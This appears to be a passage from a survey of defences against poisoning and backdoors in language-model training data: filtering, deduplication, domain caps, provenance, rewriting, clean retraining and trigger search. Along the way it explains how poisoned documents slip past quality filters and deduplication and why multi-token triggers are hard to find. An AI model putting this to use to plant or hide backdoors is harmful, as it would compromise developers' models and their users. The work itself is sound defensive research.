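Developers already remove much of the web text they collect before training, and some of their filters catch poisoned documents. *Winter Soldier* (2025) created text that teaches a model a secret response without containing that response. A standard quality classifier marked all of these texts as low quality. However, the attack was not designed to produce natural-looking text, so this result is little evidence of how well the classifier would catch poisoned text that looks natural.

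*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested the filters on published poison, including text from Poison Fountain, a project that supplies corrupted material to AI companies' web crawlers. The processing steps for FineWeb, a large public web dataset, kept 13.0% of Poison Fountain's text but only 1.6% of the part written as technical documentation. The steps for C4 kept about half of the technical part. The paper concludes that the filters removed this material because of its format. Passing the filters did not indicate accuracy, since a separate audit found that 23 of the 27 Poison Fountain documents that FineWeb kept were defective.

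One common filtering rule accepted poisoned documents from two published attacks more often than the clean originals, because the attacks lengthened short documents or replaced brief refusals with fluent answers. A classifier that scores educational value rated the poisoned answers about the same as the refusals. *P2P* (2025) reports that ONION, a well-known tool that looks for odd words, works only against attacks that alter individual characters.

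Deduplication also removes a lot of text, though for other reasons. After filtering left 38.7 billion documents in the *Olmo 3* collection, a search for exact copies, near copies and repeated passages removed 75% of them. This would stop an attacker who posts one document 250 times. It probably wouldn't stop the attack that Souly and colleagues tested, in which each document had a different opening and random tokens, and only a short trigger was common to all of them. If deduplication removes three quarters of the other documents but none of the poisoned ones, the poisoned share of the data quadruples.

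A cap on documents per source is the closest equivalent to a cap on updates per client. If a developer accepted at most ten documents from each domain, an attacker who needed 250 would have to control 25 domains. But that cap would discard nearly all of Wikipedia, and a higher cap for large sites would admit more poisoned documents that the attacker posted there from many accounts. An attacker can also avoid a domain cap entirely by spreading comments across many public discussion sites.

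Carlini and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that accepts a caption for an image only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites instead of one. The rule would also exclude anything published on only one site. They leave its design to future work. Neither kind of limit has experimental support comparable to the tests of hashes and filters. Blocklists of web addresses are already common, as *From Data to Device* (2026) notes, but a new or newly purchased domain won't be on one.

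A useful provenance record would list a document's address, collection time, hash and, if known, owner, along with the training runs that used it. A developer who found one poisoned document could then search for others from the same source and identify the models trained on any of them. The developer would need another way to find the first poisoned document, and the records would link documents on different domains only if they shared an owner or some other recorded detail.

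Other defences change the text or repair the model. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite every fine-tuning example, which may remove triggers and harmful answers without anyone identifying them. It reports success against backdoors and some poison without triggers. However, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) argues that poisoning can still work despite defences that act on the data, and rewriting billions of pretraining documents would take far more computation than rewriting a fine-tuning set.

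Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. In the Llama experiments by Souly and colleagues, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples when all the poisoned examples came first. In their pretraining experiments, it declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) instead trains a model to neutralise backdoors without knowing the attacker's trigger or intended behaviour. *P2P* does something similar by planting a harmless backdoor that the developer controls. Both papers report good results, but they tested fine-tuned models rather than models poisoned during pretraining.

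A developer can also search a finished model for triggers. *ToxScreen* (2026) tried single tokens one at a time on six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and could recover a planted token whenever the model had learned the backdoor. Some ordinary tokens also made the models misbehave, so the method needed a further measurement to tell these from planted ones. Finding the backdoor in *SilentCall* or the three-word trigger that Souly and colleagues used for Pythia would require a much larger search. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 possible single-token triggers but a thousand trillion possible three-token sequences.
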